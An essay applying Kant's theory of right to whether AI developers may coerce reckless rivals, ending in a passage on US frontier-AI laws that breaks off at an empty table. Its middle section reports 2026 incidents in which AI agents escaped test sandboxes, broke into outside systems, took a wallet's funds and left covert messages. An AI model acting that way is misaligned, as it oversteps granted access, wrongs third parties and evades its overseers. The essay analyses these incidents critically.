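# Kant on coercing reckless AI developers: what the state may do and what rivals may not

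## Kant on when force is rightful and who may use it

Immanuel Kant, the Prussian philosopher best known for his ethics, also wrote a theory of law. He published it in January 1797 as the *Doctrine of Right*, the first half of the *Metaphysics of Morals*. In it he asked what people may force one another to do, which is a narrower question than how they ought to live. He argued that force is rightful when it stops a wrong against someone's freedom, and that the enforcement of rights belongs to public authority, meaning a legislature, an executive and courts that act in everyone's name under law.

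Both parts apply when a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) comes to believe that a rival is endangering everyone. The developer could ask legislators for a law, sue, or get other companies to shut the rival out. Its staff could leak documents or block the rival's doors, and its engineers could secretly ruin the rival's training runs. Kant sorts these options by whether the rival has wronged anybody and by who is using the force, rather than by how much harm each would do or prevent.

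In this problem, a "reckless" developer knowingly takes an unjustified risk with what belongs to others, including their lives, and a "careful" one doesn't. These are only roles, and a real company might fill either one, or each at different times.

### The Universal Principle of Right

Before giving his principle, Kant limits what it covers. In *The Science of Right*, W. Hastie's English translation of the 1797 book, he says that right concerns only people's outward dealings with one another. It covers what they choose to do, but not their mere wishes or their purposes. When a merchant buys goods, the question of right is whether both sides dealt freely, regardless of whether the merchant makes a profit.

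Within that territory, the test of a right action is whether it "can coexist with everyone's freedom in accordance with a universal law" (6:230), in the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy*. This is the Universal Principle of Right. (The numbers give volume and page in the German edition that the Prussian Academy began in 1900, so 6:230 is page 230 of volume 6. Scholars cite Kant this way whatever translation they use.)

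Kant uses "freedom" here to mean independence from being constrained by another person's choice (6:237), rather than free will or having many options. Free people can set and pursue their own ends without anyone else's permission. Ripstein's *Authority and Coercion* (2004), an influential modern account of Kant's view, uses the example of a slave with a kind master. The slave may have many options but is still unfree, because all of them depend on the master's permission.

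Someone can also violate a person's freedom in this sense without making him worse off. If a prankster ties a balloon to a sleeping man's toe and removes it before he wakes, the man is no worse off, but on Ripstein's reading the prankster has wronged him by using his body for a purpose he didn't share. John Stuart Mill, whom Ripstein treats as Kant's main opponent on this point, starts from harm and would have trouble explaining what the prankster did wrong.

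The principle applies only to outward acts. Kant writes that a person who is indifferent to other people's freedom, or even wishes to infringe it, does no wrong as long as no outward act follows. This separates duties of right, which others may enforce, from duties of virtue, which bind only the conscience. Kant's standard example of a duty of right is a debt. The creditor can have the money taken without first convincing the debtor that reason requires payment.

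Guyer, in *The Moral Foundation of Right* (2025), gives two reasons for not enforcing duties of virtue. Nobody can force another person to adopt an end or a motive, and nobody has the moral standing to try. So an AI executive who privately doesn't care whether humanity survives, but who runs the company within everyone's rights, has at most failed in a duty of virtue. Even well-deserved charges of greed or vanity don't entitle anyone to force a developer to do anything.

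### Hindering a hindrance

Coercion is force, or the threat of it, that restricts what someone can choose to do. On its face it is exactly what the principle forbids. Kant's argument that it can nonetheless be right takes up one paragraph (6:231), and it goes like this:

1. Whatever resists an obstacle to some effect helps that effect along. Someone who pulls away the hand that is holding a door shut helps the door to open.
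2. A wrong is a hindrance to freedom. It gets in the way of something another person could do under a law that is the same for all.
3. Coercion is a hindrance to freedom too. Kant doesn't pretend otherwise.
4. Suppose, then, that someone's use of freedom is itself a wrong. Coercion that opposes it hinders a hindrance, and by step 1 it is consistent with everyone's freedom under universal laws.
5. It follows that every right carries with it a title to coerce anyone who violates it.

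In step 5, Kant holds that having a right is the same thing as being entitled to compel others. This is a stronger claim than that people may defend their rights because rights are important.

The mechanical picture can mislead because it suggests a sum in which one push cancels another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry comes close to reading it that way, treating the freedom the wrongdoer loses as equal to the freedom the victim regains. Ripstein's version needs no measuring. A thief who has to give back a coat loses nothing that was ever the thief's, so there is no loss on that side to weigh. The same is true of someone who takes the wrong coat by honest mistake. The owner has a right to get it back because it is the owner's coat, not because returning it will teach people to be more careful.

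For Kant, a wrong doesn't have to be deliberate for force against it to be rightful, so a developer that in fact violates someone's rights isn't protected by its sincerity. Good results alone don't justify force either. If a careful developer says that stopping its rival would save a million lives in expectation, that is enormously important, but it isn't the kind of reason Kant requires. To give one, the developer has to say whose right the rival is violating and by what act.

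The argument covers both preventing a wrong, as when an owner holds on to a coat that someone is trying to take, and undoing a wrong afterwards, by returning the thing or paying for the damage. It is a little less obvious that the argument covers threats. Philipp-Alexander Hirsch points out, in a chapter of Brecher and Hirsch's *Sanctions and Coercion* (2025), that Kant has physical force in mind at 6:231, which blocks an action, whereas a threat works on a person through fear. Ripstein extends the argument to threats on the ground that right does not require any particular motive, so people may respect each other's property only because they expect to have to pay for violations. A state that deals with companies mostly through fines and court orders needs that extension.

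### Wrongs and disappointed hopes

Whether force is rightful depends on what counts as a hindrance. An act is a hindrance if it takes or interferes with something another person has a right to. Making someone's prospects worse, even much worse, is not enough.

The philosopher John Simmons, who is closer to Locke than to Kant, once listed everyday acts by which, he thought, one person places everybody else under obligations. One was buying a rare stamp that many others were saving up for. In *Three Defects in the State of Nature* (2009), a chapter of his book *Force and Freedom*, Ripstein uses the same example against him. The disappointed collectors had no right to the stamp while its previous owner had it, and they have none now. "Only their hopes have been dashed," and they can still make the new owner an offer.

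Ripstein's earlier article has a case in which the loss is more tangible. One neighbour grows porcini mushrooms in the shade of another's dilapidated garage. The garage comes down and the mushrooms die. The grower has suffered a real harm, but the grower still has everything there was ever a right to, namely the back yard. The shade was good luck. (It makes no difference whether the neighbour removes something or adds it. A new garage that puts someone's sunflowers in the dark is no wrong either.)

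The same distinction applies to AI companies. Suppose a rival releases a better model and a company loses half its customers within a month. The company may go bankrupt, but the rival has wronged nobody, because the customers were never the company's to keep. If the rival instead breaks into the company's servers and deletes its training data, that is a hindrance, even if the company had a full backup and lost only an afternoon's work. The cases differ in whose things the rival acted on, and the size of the loss is irrelevant.

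If a customer breaks a contract to leave for a rival, the company has a complaint, but on Ripstein's account only against the customer, because a contract gives rights only against the other party to it. Many legal systems, however, also let the company sue a rival that lured the customer away.

Much of what careful developers object to in reckless ones violates nobody's rights. If a rival releases its models early, other developers feel pressure to hurry. If it pays researchers double, safety teams elsewhere shrink. These effects may be bad for the world, and they may be good grounds for a new law, but nobody had a right that the rival go slowly or pay less. Raising the odds that a great many people die is harder to classify. Nobody has lost anything yet, but people's own bodies and lives are at stake, and it is unclear whether a risk can count as a hindrance to freedom before it causes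 harm.

### Why a right to coerce does not license everyone to coerce

Kant did not think that anyone who sees a wrong may stop it. The argument at 6:231 could be read that way on its own, because it does not specify who is to do the hindering. Kant's reasons for rejecting such a general licence begin with a distinction between two kinds of right.

Innate right is the right each person has from birth to independence from others' choice, including control of one's own body. Acquired rights arise from some act, such as taking possession of land or signing a contract. In Kant's example, anyone who wrenches an apple out of a man's hand wrongs him whether or not the apple is his, because the wrong is done to his person. If he has put the apple down and walked away, someone who picks it up wrongs him only if the apple is his. Ownership holds even when the owner is elsewhere, and it puts duties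 on people who never agreed to them. Nearly everything an AI company has, including its data, chips, model weights and contracts, is held by acquired right.

Kant then asks what would happen to such rights in a "state of nature", where private people deal with one another without public institutions. Ripstein reads him as identifying three separate defects in that condition, one in making law, one in enforcing it and one in judgement, each of which requires its own branch of government.

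The defect in lawmaking is that one person's choice, a unilateral will, cannot by itself bind others. If someone fences off a field and announces that everyone must keep out, the announcement alone gives nobody a duty to obey. This is so even if the arrangement is good for them, because nobody has a right to force other people into schemes that benefit them, or to hold them to a bargain they would have struck but didn't. Simmons thinks people bind each other like this all the time, when they write wills, register patents or occupy a public tennis court. Ripstein answers that these examples presuppose public institutions (a patent needs a patent office) and that Simmons's other examples create no new duties. Only an omnilateral will, the will of everyone together as public institutions express it, can bind all, and the legislature is the branch that lays down law in its name.

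Kant says that the combined will of two people, or of any other particular group, is as one-sided as the will of one person. He says this would be true even if everyone else on earth told one man to give up what he held. So a developer that forces its rivals to follow its safety standard, however good the standard is, is making law on its own authority, and so are ten developers acting together.

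Kant argues that the defect in enforcement remains even if everybody agrees about who owns what, because people still have no assurance that others will respect their property. If one company leaves its rival's property alone with no guarantee that the rival will do the same, it lets the rival treat the company's property as available for the rival's own purposes. Nobody has a duty of right to accept such one-sided terms, or to wait for what Kant calls bitter experience before objecting. Private strength can't supply the guarantee, because the security of people's rights would then depend on who had the most guards. An executive can supply it, because it has power over all of them and gives victims back what they have lost, which also takes away most of the point of violating rights.

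The defect in judgement is the one that bears most directly on AI safety. Parties to a dispute can accept the same rule, know the same facts and act in good faith, and still disagree about how the rule applies. The duty of reasonable care, for example, has to be a standard that neither side sets. Ripstein insists that it can't mean doing one's honest best, because other people's safety would then depend on how good that best happened to be. It also can't mean whatever the potential victims think is enough. If one developer considers a set of safeguards adequate and another considers it grossly reckless, neither has to give way to the other's opinion. They need a judge. The highest court's decision can be wrong, but it is final because the court has public authority to decide for everyone.

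Kant doesn't treat every disagreement as a dispute for a court to resolve. Someone who "disagrees" that murder is forbidden has no such dispute, and Ripstein says flatly that the proper response to that person is force. Sincere disagreements about how much testing is enough, however, are disputes a court can resolve.

Kant says the three defects would arise however good and right-loving people might be. The English philosopher John Locke, by contrast, gave private people a right to punish and worried mainly that they would be biased in their own favour. That worry would not rule out an unusually fair-minded enforcer, but Kant's argument does. The careful developer therefore has no authority over its rival, even if it has better motives, evidence and engineers.

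The state can tax, quarantine and settle disputes because it acts for everyone under law. It didn't get these powers from private people, who never had them. When it acts outside the law, it loses that standing. On Ripstein's account, an official who acts without any authorising law is just another person acting on private initiative. The laws themselves are also limited. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Kant refuses to let a state impose a conception of happiness on its citizens, because that would treat them as children. A government that restricted AI because it thought people would be happier without it would have the wrong kind of reason.

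The obvious complaint is that public authority may be slow, badly informed or missing from the field altogether. If no statute deals with frontier AI, aren't the developers in a state of nature after all? On Kant's view, probably not. A legal system with courts has an authorised way to answer any question about rights that comes up, including questions that no legislature foresaw, so a gap in regulation doesn't dissolve the rightful condition, which is Kant's name for life under public authority. (Two rivals in different countries are a harder case, since Kant thought that states themselves stood to one another in something like a state of nature.)

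That is hard to tell someone who expects a disaster before the legislature acts. Kant's best reply is that if a sincere belief that someone is dangerous were enough to justify private force, it would also justify force by the reckless developer, who may be equally convinced that the careful developer is the real danger.

### The force that private people keep

Kant still allows people to use private force to defend their own bodies. This right is innate, so no legislature has to create it, and it doesn't depend on assurance from others because it only keeps them off. By extension, people may defend whatever they are physically holding, because nobody can take it without touching or moving them. Kant calls this blameless defence (6:235) and says that moderation in using it is a matter for ethics, not a duty of right. He distinguishes this defence from force used out of necessity against someone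 who has attacked nobody, because he holds that necessity can never make a wrong lawful.

In a state of nature, the right of self-defence is very wide. Ripstein says that a person facing apparent aggression may use force before finding out whether the threat is real, since nobody else's judgement counts. If two people each sincerely believe the other is the attacker, both may use force. Under a state, the right is much narrower. People who claim self-defence must prove it in court, and if they fail, the law treats them as the aggressors.

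The right also ends when the attack ends. The coat example shows that the owner is entitled to have the coat, not that the owner may later take it back by force. *Three Defects in the State of Nature* limits private force over external things to cases where taking the thing would interfere with the holder's person. Any other force to secure an object is aggression, and the other party may resist it.

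This allows an AI company to do fairly little on its own. Its guards may hold on to a drive that an intruder is trying to pull out of their hands. It may lock its doors, encrypt its files and cut an attacker's connection, since none of that touches anything belonging to the attacker. But it must go through a court to break into the rival's network and wipe a stolen copy, because it no longer possesses the copy and never possessed the network.

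Ripstein writes that innate right lets people interfere with another's person only to protect their own, so a careful developer could not rely on it to justify using force in defense of everybody. Most legal systems do allow a bystander to defend a stranger under attack, but on his account public law would have to grant this permission and set its bounds. Even then, the permission fits an attack in progress, with an attacker in view, much better than a forecast about what a rival's next model might do.

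### What other Kant scholars dispute

This account of the three defects is Ripstein's reconstruction, one reading among several. Interpreters have argued longest over whether right depends on Kant's ethics at all. His ethics starts from the categorical imperative, the command to act only on principles that one could will as universal law, and from the idea that persons are ends in themselves. Marcus Willaschek, Allen Wood and Thomas Pogge have argued that the theory of right does not depend on these ideas. One of their reasons is that right is linked to coercion, and it seems odd to derive a law that forced obedience can satisfy from a morality of self-government.

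Guyer rejects this view and treats right as the enforceable part of morality, as Kant's predecessors did. Hirsch argues that the point about coercion counts against the independence readers. Pushing a person needs a justification, while pushing a stone doesn't, because persons are ends in themselves and others may not use them as mere means. So without the ethics, the problem that 6:231 is meant to solve wouldn't exist. He adds that the independence readers can explain why it would be prudent to respect others' freedom, but not why anyone has to.

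The two sides disagree about where Ripstein belongs. The introduction to Brecher and Hirsch's *Law and Morality in Kant* (2026), the volume that contains Hirsch's chapter, puts him among the independence readers, while Guyer lists him among those closest to his own approach. The debate between the two sides may matter less for the problem of the reckless rival than its length suggests, because both accept that rights are enforceable and differ over what makes them binding.

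Disagreement over the state of nature matters more in practice. Some scholars focus almost entirely on assurance and others on judgement, and not all of them accept that the defects have nothing to do with human nature. B. Sharon Byrd and Joachim Hruschka connect the assurance argument with Kant's doctrine of radical evil. They have some support in the passage on assurance, where Kant says that people can find in themselves a natural inclination to play the master over others. But a page or two later he says that public law is needed however well disposed people are, which favours Ripstein. If Byrd and Hruschka are right, an enforcer of proven good character would be somewhat less objectionable than Ripstein allows.

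Another dispute is over how much of law depends on existing institutions. George Pavlakos, in *The Kantian Legal Relation as Radical Non-Positivism*, uses Kant's account of legal obligation to argue against treating state law as the main model of law. On such a view, a developer could owe enforceable duties to people whom no statute yet protects, but it wouldn't follow that a competitor may enforce them.

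The dispute that could help the careful developer most is over whether the boundaries of the body are clear enough without public law. Ripstein reads Guyer's earlier work as saying that they are, so that the state is needed mainly to settle property. If so, a threat to people's lives might leave more room for private judgement than a quarrel over data does. Ripstein disagrees, and gives the example of someone who shouts loudly enough to startle a person standing at the edge of a cliff, without touching them. Counting the molecules of air that the shout displaced won't settle whether the shouter wronged that person.

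## Break-ins by AI agents in 2026: when recklessness wrongs others

In 2026 several frontier developers disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other people's computer systems. An agent is a model that works through a long task on its own, running programs and visiting websites. Most of the break-ins described here happened during tests of hacking ability, and the companies say nobody meant the agents to attack real targets. The break-ins are fairly easy to judge by Kant's standard, but the risk of a much larger disaster, which hasn't hurt anybody yet, is harder to judge.

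### What the developers reported

In a technical report, OpenAI traces the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. The test ran in a sealed environment, with some safeguards switched off so that the results would show the models' full ability. On 8 July agents began getting out through a flaw in supporting software. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, found other people's login details exposed on the internet, and got into the company's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories, credentials and some internal data.

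Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its models on 20 July, after alarms on its own network, and disclosed this the next day. In that notice, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test, and in a later report it called their actions "unintended".

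Another break-in happened earlier but came to light later. Before dawn on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The details come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the responsible agency at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. OpenAI wrote that the model had read parts of the portal's program files and settings and had created a small test file on the server, but that it had found no evidence that the model reached patients' records.

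Australia's acting prime minister called the impact of the OpenAI agent's breach "relatively minor" because the agent had reached only aggregated statistics (Xinhua, *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable*, 2026). The government still sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). By mid-October, OpenAI's public list of incidents involving misbehaving agents had grown to 19 (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026).

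OpenAI's July announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three break-ins. In each, the instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

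Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the test's fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. It then used credentials from one of those systems to get further into a security company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after identifying the target as real.

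On 9 September Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. The July search had missed it, and staff came across it while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. In July Anthropic had called the first three cases closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September it thought the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and it called their behaviour "recklessness".

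Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

### Why entry is a wrong even when it does little damage

Hugging Face owns its servers and never agreed to their use for passing OpenAI's test. That is enough to make the break-in a hindrance in Kant's sense. The amount of damage affects only how much the developer might owe.

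The Medicare case resembles Ripstein's example of the prankster with the balloon. Although the test file was tiny and the statistics were dull, OpenAI's agent made a public agency's server carry out instructions for a purpose the agency had not chosen. The acting prime minister may well have been right that the harm was minor, but an act that does little harm can still wrong someone.

People don't lose their property by being careless with it. The portal was open to the public, and anyone could have found the login details used against Hugging Face, but neither fact amounted to permission to break in, just as a shop's open door doesn't invite customers into the safe. Forlini describes another OpenAI incident that raised the same issue. A model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it, and used it to pay for something its task required. The model's written reasoning included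 the thought that the funds were "effectively abandoned", since anyone could have stolen them. But only the owner can abandon a thing, and Kant's man who puts down his apple and walks away still owns it.

By the same test, a good deal of alarming behaviour does not wrong others. Before they reached Hugging Face, the agents had taken over software inside OpenAI's own research network. That wronged no outsider, because a company may take risks with its own equipment, but it did give OpenAI a warning.

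### Whether a developer answers for what nobody intended

Kant holds that persons can be responsible for what they do and things can't (6:223). If an AI agent counts as a thing, as the law now treats it, then either nobody is responsible for its break-in, as with storm damage, or some person or company is. Kant calls a wrong a crime if the person knows it is wrong, but he says an unintentional wrong may still be the person's fault. So a developer that meant no harm is not a criminal in Kant's sense, but it may still be responsible for the break-in.

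How responsible OpenAI is depends on what the victim asks for. Like the owner of the coat taken by mistake, Hugging Face can require OpenAI to hand over or destroy the copied code without proving anyone's state of mind. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told reporters that he believed there had been "no malicious intent", according to The Record. That is a good reason not to punish anyone, but it doesn't affect who owns the code.

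Payment for damage is more difficult, and the developers have a serious objection to it. Nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target, whereas the man with the wrong coat at least chose to pick it up. A dog that slips its lead might be a better comparison. In *Private Wrongs* (2016), his book on the civil wrongs for which courts award damages, Ripstein holds that people who damage another's property by accident wrong the owner only if they failed to take reasonable care. On this view, a developer that had taken reasonable care would have been unlucky but done no wrong.

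Unlike someone who merely keeps a dog, these developers had set their models to break into computers and had removed the safeguards that normally stop them. OpenAI had also trained its research model to be highly persistent. After that, everybody else's safety depended mostly on the test environment being sealed off, so taking reasonable care largely meant checking that it was. Anthropic concedes that it would have found the problem sooner if it had checked every route to the internet beforehand and watched the tests as they ran.

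A court could plausibly find either company negligent, though suits over the break-ins raise difficulties. Anthropic said that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", even though an outside firm had built the tests. It thereby committed to making repairs without admitting liability.

### What it takes to prove recklessness

A reckless developer knows about a danger and goes ahead anyway, whereas a negligent one fails to take care that it should have taken. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code (1962), which many American states have drawn on, defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would act. To prove recklessness, an accuser has to show that the developer knew it was endangering what belongs to others and that its reasons weren't good enough.

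OpenAI's own chronology supplies some evidence of knowledge:

- Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about a hacking test. The staff on call traced the activity to the agents and advised that the run did not have to stop.
- On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the supporting software. The company took that software offline and closed the holes it had found.
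- On 7 July the tests resumed. Agents began getting out again the next day.

A separate episode suggests that OpenAI knew of such behaviour earlier. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had also been leaving each other messages on an outside German wiki, and that this stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site. The researchers who traced the activity concluded from a visitor log that OpenAI staff had probably found out and shut the agents down, which is a reasonable inference. OpenAI later accepted that its agents had written to several websites. In a statement reprinted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it said it had historically treated misalignment (behaviour its developers didn't want) "largely as a research question".

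In the company's defence, it made repairs before it restarted the tests, and the agents then got out through a flaw that nobody had known about. It also says that the leaders in charge of incident response hadn't grasped what the message board meant. In a large company, the relevant knowledge can be spread among many people, none of whom knows enough to be reckless. Up to 5 July the record looks more like negligence than recklessness. The restart two days later is the most damaging part, but whether it was reckless depends on what the people who approved it knew, and the published chronology doesn't make that clear.

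Anthropic's account points away from recklessness, at least about the open connection, because it says that neither it nor its partner knew the connection was there. It did know that its models had shown milder versions of the same behaviour, since it had published descriptions of them. (When Anthropic calls its models reckless, it is describing how they behaved in the tests. A reckless model doesn't prove a reckless company, any more than a vicious dog proves a vicious owner.)

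Knowledge of the much larger danger, that advanced AI might kill a great many people, is easier to prove because company leaders have talked about it in public. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at an Axios event in September 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going really badly. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, gave a 20% chance of "annihilation" on Joe Rogan's podcast the same year.

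OpenAI has not published a number of this kind, but its *How we think about safety and alignment* lists "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" among the possible outcomes. Its *Preparedness Framework* is meant to guard against "severe harm", which includes the death or grave injury of thousands of people. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Ten days later the company itself said much the same, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

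These statements show awareness of risk, which is only half of recklessness. Leaders who make them usually add that if they stopped, somebody less careful would take the lead, and that argument at least needs an answer. Amodei's figure is about AI in general and doesn't measure how much danger any one company's next model adds. If courts treated candour as proof of guilt, leaders would quickly learn to keep quiet. Test results, internal warnings and the company's response to them are better evidence than interviews.

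### Risk that has not yet injured anyone

A break-in happens on a particular date and has a victim. Philosophers of law disagree about whether a developer wrongs anyone by training a dangerous model if the developer has not yet touched anyone's body or entered anyone's system.

In *Private Wrongs*, Ripstein answers that it hasn't. People have a right to their bodies and their property, but no separate right to a particular level of safety. A driver who speeds down a street and hits nobody has wronged none of the residents, because the wrong is complete only when the careless driving injures someone. This fits his view of the mushroom grower, and the state may still make speeding an offence.

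This view gives a strange result for extinction, because the wrong would be complete only once everyone was dead. Relatives or a prosecutor can go to court over a murder, but nobody would be left to do so after extinction. Ripstein's defenders can reply that Kant allows force to prevent wrongs as well as to undo them, so nobody has to wait for the injury. That reply works best when an attack is plainly on its way, and less well for a small chance of disaster at some point in the next several years.

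John Oberdiek argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that exposing someone to a risk can itself wrong them. He compares it to setting a trap on a path. Even if the walker never goes that way, the trap takes away a route she could have used safely, and so slightly narrows her options. He accepts that some risks are permissible, but holds that people who impose them must be able to justify them to those who bear them.

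In *Risk, Harm, Interests, and Rights* (2007), Stephen Perry argues that risk is not a harm in itself. Kritika Maheshwari, in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm* (2021), rejects the idea that risk damages autonomy. If a risky act injures nobody, it is hard to say what anyone lost.

Oberdiek's view works better for extinction than for ordinary dangers, since a walker can take another path but nobody can avoid a catastrophe that reaches everyone. It isn't quite Kant's view, though, because Oberdiek cares about having enough acceptable options, and the slave with a kind master may have plenty. Maheshwari and Sven Nyholm come closer to Kant in *Dominating Risk Impositions* (2022), where they argue that some risks wrong people by putting them under someone else's unchecked power. If everyone's survival depends on whether one company thinks its own tests are good enough, everyone is subject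 to that company's choice, even if it chooses well.

Kant wrote something similar about neighbours who share no common law. In a footnote to *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he says that such a neighbour wrongs me simply by living in that condition, even if he has done nothing, because he is a standing threat to me (8:349). So Kant didn't think that every wrong requires an injury. But he lets people demand only that the neighbour either join them under a common law or move away. A developer in a country with courts already lives under common law, so the footnote mostly supports making that law cover the danger, and it doesn't permit anyone to attack the developer.

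The remaining position starts from the fact that nobody could seek a remedy after an extinction. Hugging Face survived its break-in, and Delangue could afterwards ask for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, among other things, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that humanity can't manage such dangers by trial and error, because it would not be around to learn from the error. The economist Steven Shavell found in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that the threat of lawsuits works badly when the damage would exceed what the injurer could pay, and that rules set in advance work better in such cases.

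Bostrom and Shavell both reason from consequences, but a Kantian can reach the same conclusion from the idea that a right is a title to compel. Compulsion can often come after the violation, as when a court orders someone to return a thing or pay for it. But no one could enforce the right to life after an act that killed everyone, so for that right to have any force against such an act, the compulsion must come beforehand.

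This seems the strongest of the three positions when the risk is extinction. Every death is beyond remedy for the person who dies, but a defender can argue that the position doesn't forbid cars, because courts and relatives outlive a road accident and keep the rule against careless driving in force. But the position includes no threshold for how likely the catastrophe has to be. Somebody can imagine almost any large experiment ending the world, and if imagining it were enough, anyone could stop anyone. Sincere people will put the threshold in different places, so on Kant's account a public authority has to set it.

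### A 1% chance of killing everyone

Suppose a developer's next model has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. The expected death toll is then 80 million, nearly the population of Germany. Even a 0.01% chance gives 800,000 expected deaths. A legislature's job includes taking such figures into account.

Still, the multiplication doesn't show that the developer is wronging anyone. An asteroid with a 1% chance of wiping out humanity gives the same total, and an asteroid can't wrong anybody. If the developer believed that its model had a 2% chance of preventing some other extinction, the sum would favour training it. The developer could then claim a right to gamble with the lives of people who had never agreed, and a saboteur at a rival company could use similar arithmetic to claim a right to wreck the data centre, but Kant would reject both claims.

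The risk can also be judged by what each person faces, since no one person suffers 80 million deaths. Each person has a 1% chance of being killed, and each has the same complaint whether 8 billion others share the danger or only eight do. That chance is nearly ninety times an American's yearly risk of dying on the road, which is roughly 1 in 8,700 (about 39,000 deaths among some 340 million people).

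Drivers also impose the danger on one another, within speed limits set by a public authority. George Fletcher made this kind of exchange central to *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972). He argued that people who expose each other to similar risks have no complaint, but that someone who imposes a much greater risk than he receives owes compensation for the harm it causes. The public exposes a frontier developer to far less than a 1% chance of death.

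For Kant, the question is therefore whether the developer is risking other people's lives on terms that couldn't hold for everyone, with no law made in everyone's name to permit it. The 1% is relevant because it is far above the risks people ordinarily accept from each other. Multiplying it by 8 billion people makes the matter more urgent, but doesn't give any private person the authority to act. The 1% is also only a supposition. Published estimates of the real chance are personal judgements that vary widely, and a court would want to know the basis for any such number.

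### Careful developers have had break-ins too

Anthropic has always presented itself as putting safety first, and its September assessment calls for a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing AI development. The earliest known break-in by its model, Claude, came about six months before the one at Hugging Face. By Kant's test, the organisations whose systems Claude entered were wronged in the same way as Hugging Face. If a break-in were enough to permit rivals to use force against a developer, Anthropic's rivals could have used force against it, and Anthropic could have used force against OpenAI, Google and Meta.

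Public bodies run the same risk. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In that case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

How the companies acted afterwards might distinguish the careful from the reckless better than the break-ins do. Anthropic searched for its incidents, stopped its hacking tests on the day it first saw signs of trouble, and began telling the victims within days. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face intrusion after the victim had announced it, and took about a month to tell Australia what its security team had written down. Anthropic looks worse in other respects. OpenAI's agents had to break through a barrier, while Anthropic's went through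 an opening that nobody had checked, and Anthropic did not notice the January break-in for about seven months.

Anthropic also got its own case wrong at first. In July it largely accepted what its models had written about believing they were in a simulation, and reached the milder conclusion. About six weeks later, after experiments that reran the models with altered evidence, it decided that it had been too trusting and, to its credit, published the correction. It made the original mistake even though it had the full transcripts, its own staff and every reason to look hard. It would have had much less information in judging a rival.

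## The California, New York and Illinois laws: state coercion of AI developers

On Kant's account, a public authority has to decide how much danger a developer may impose on other people. Three American states have begun to do so. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter version, according to *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and amendments to it the following March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026.

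These laws take the form Kant requires. Elected legislatures made them, public officials enforce them, and a company that denies breaking them can defend itself in court. It is less clear that they use force against wrongs, because most of the conduct they punish is a failure to publish or report something.

### Whom the laws cover

The three statutes share most of their wording. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers.

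The laws target "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

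The laws differ mainly in their timing and penalties. The New York entries below come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Illinois entries come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, except for the fines, which come from the version that the Illinois Senate passed.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
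|---|---|---|---|
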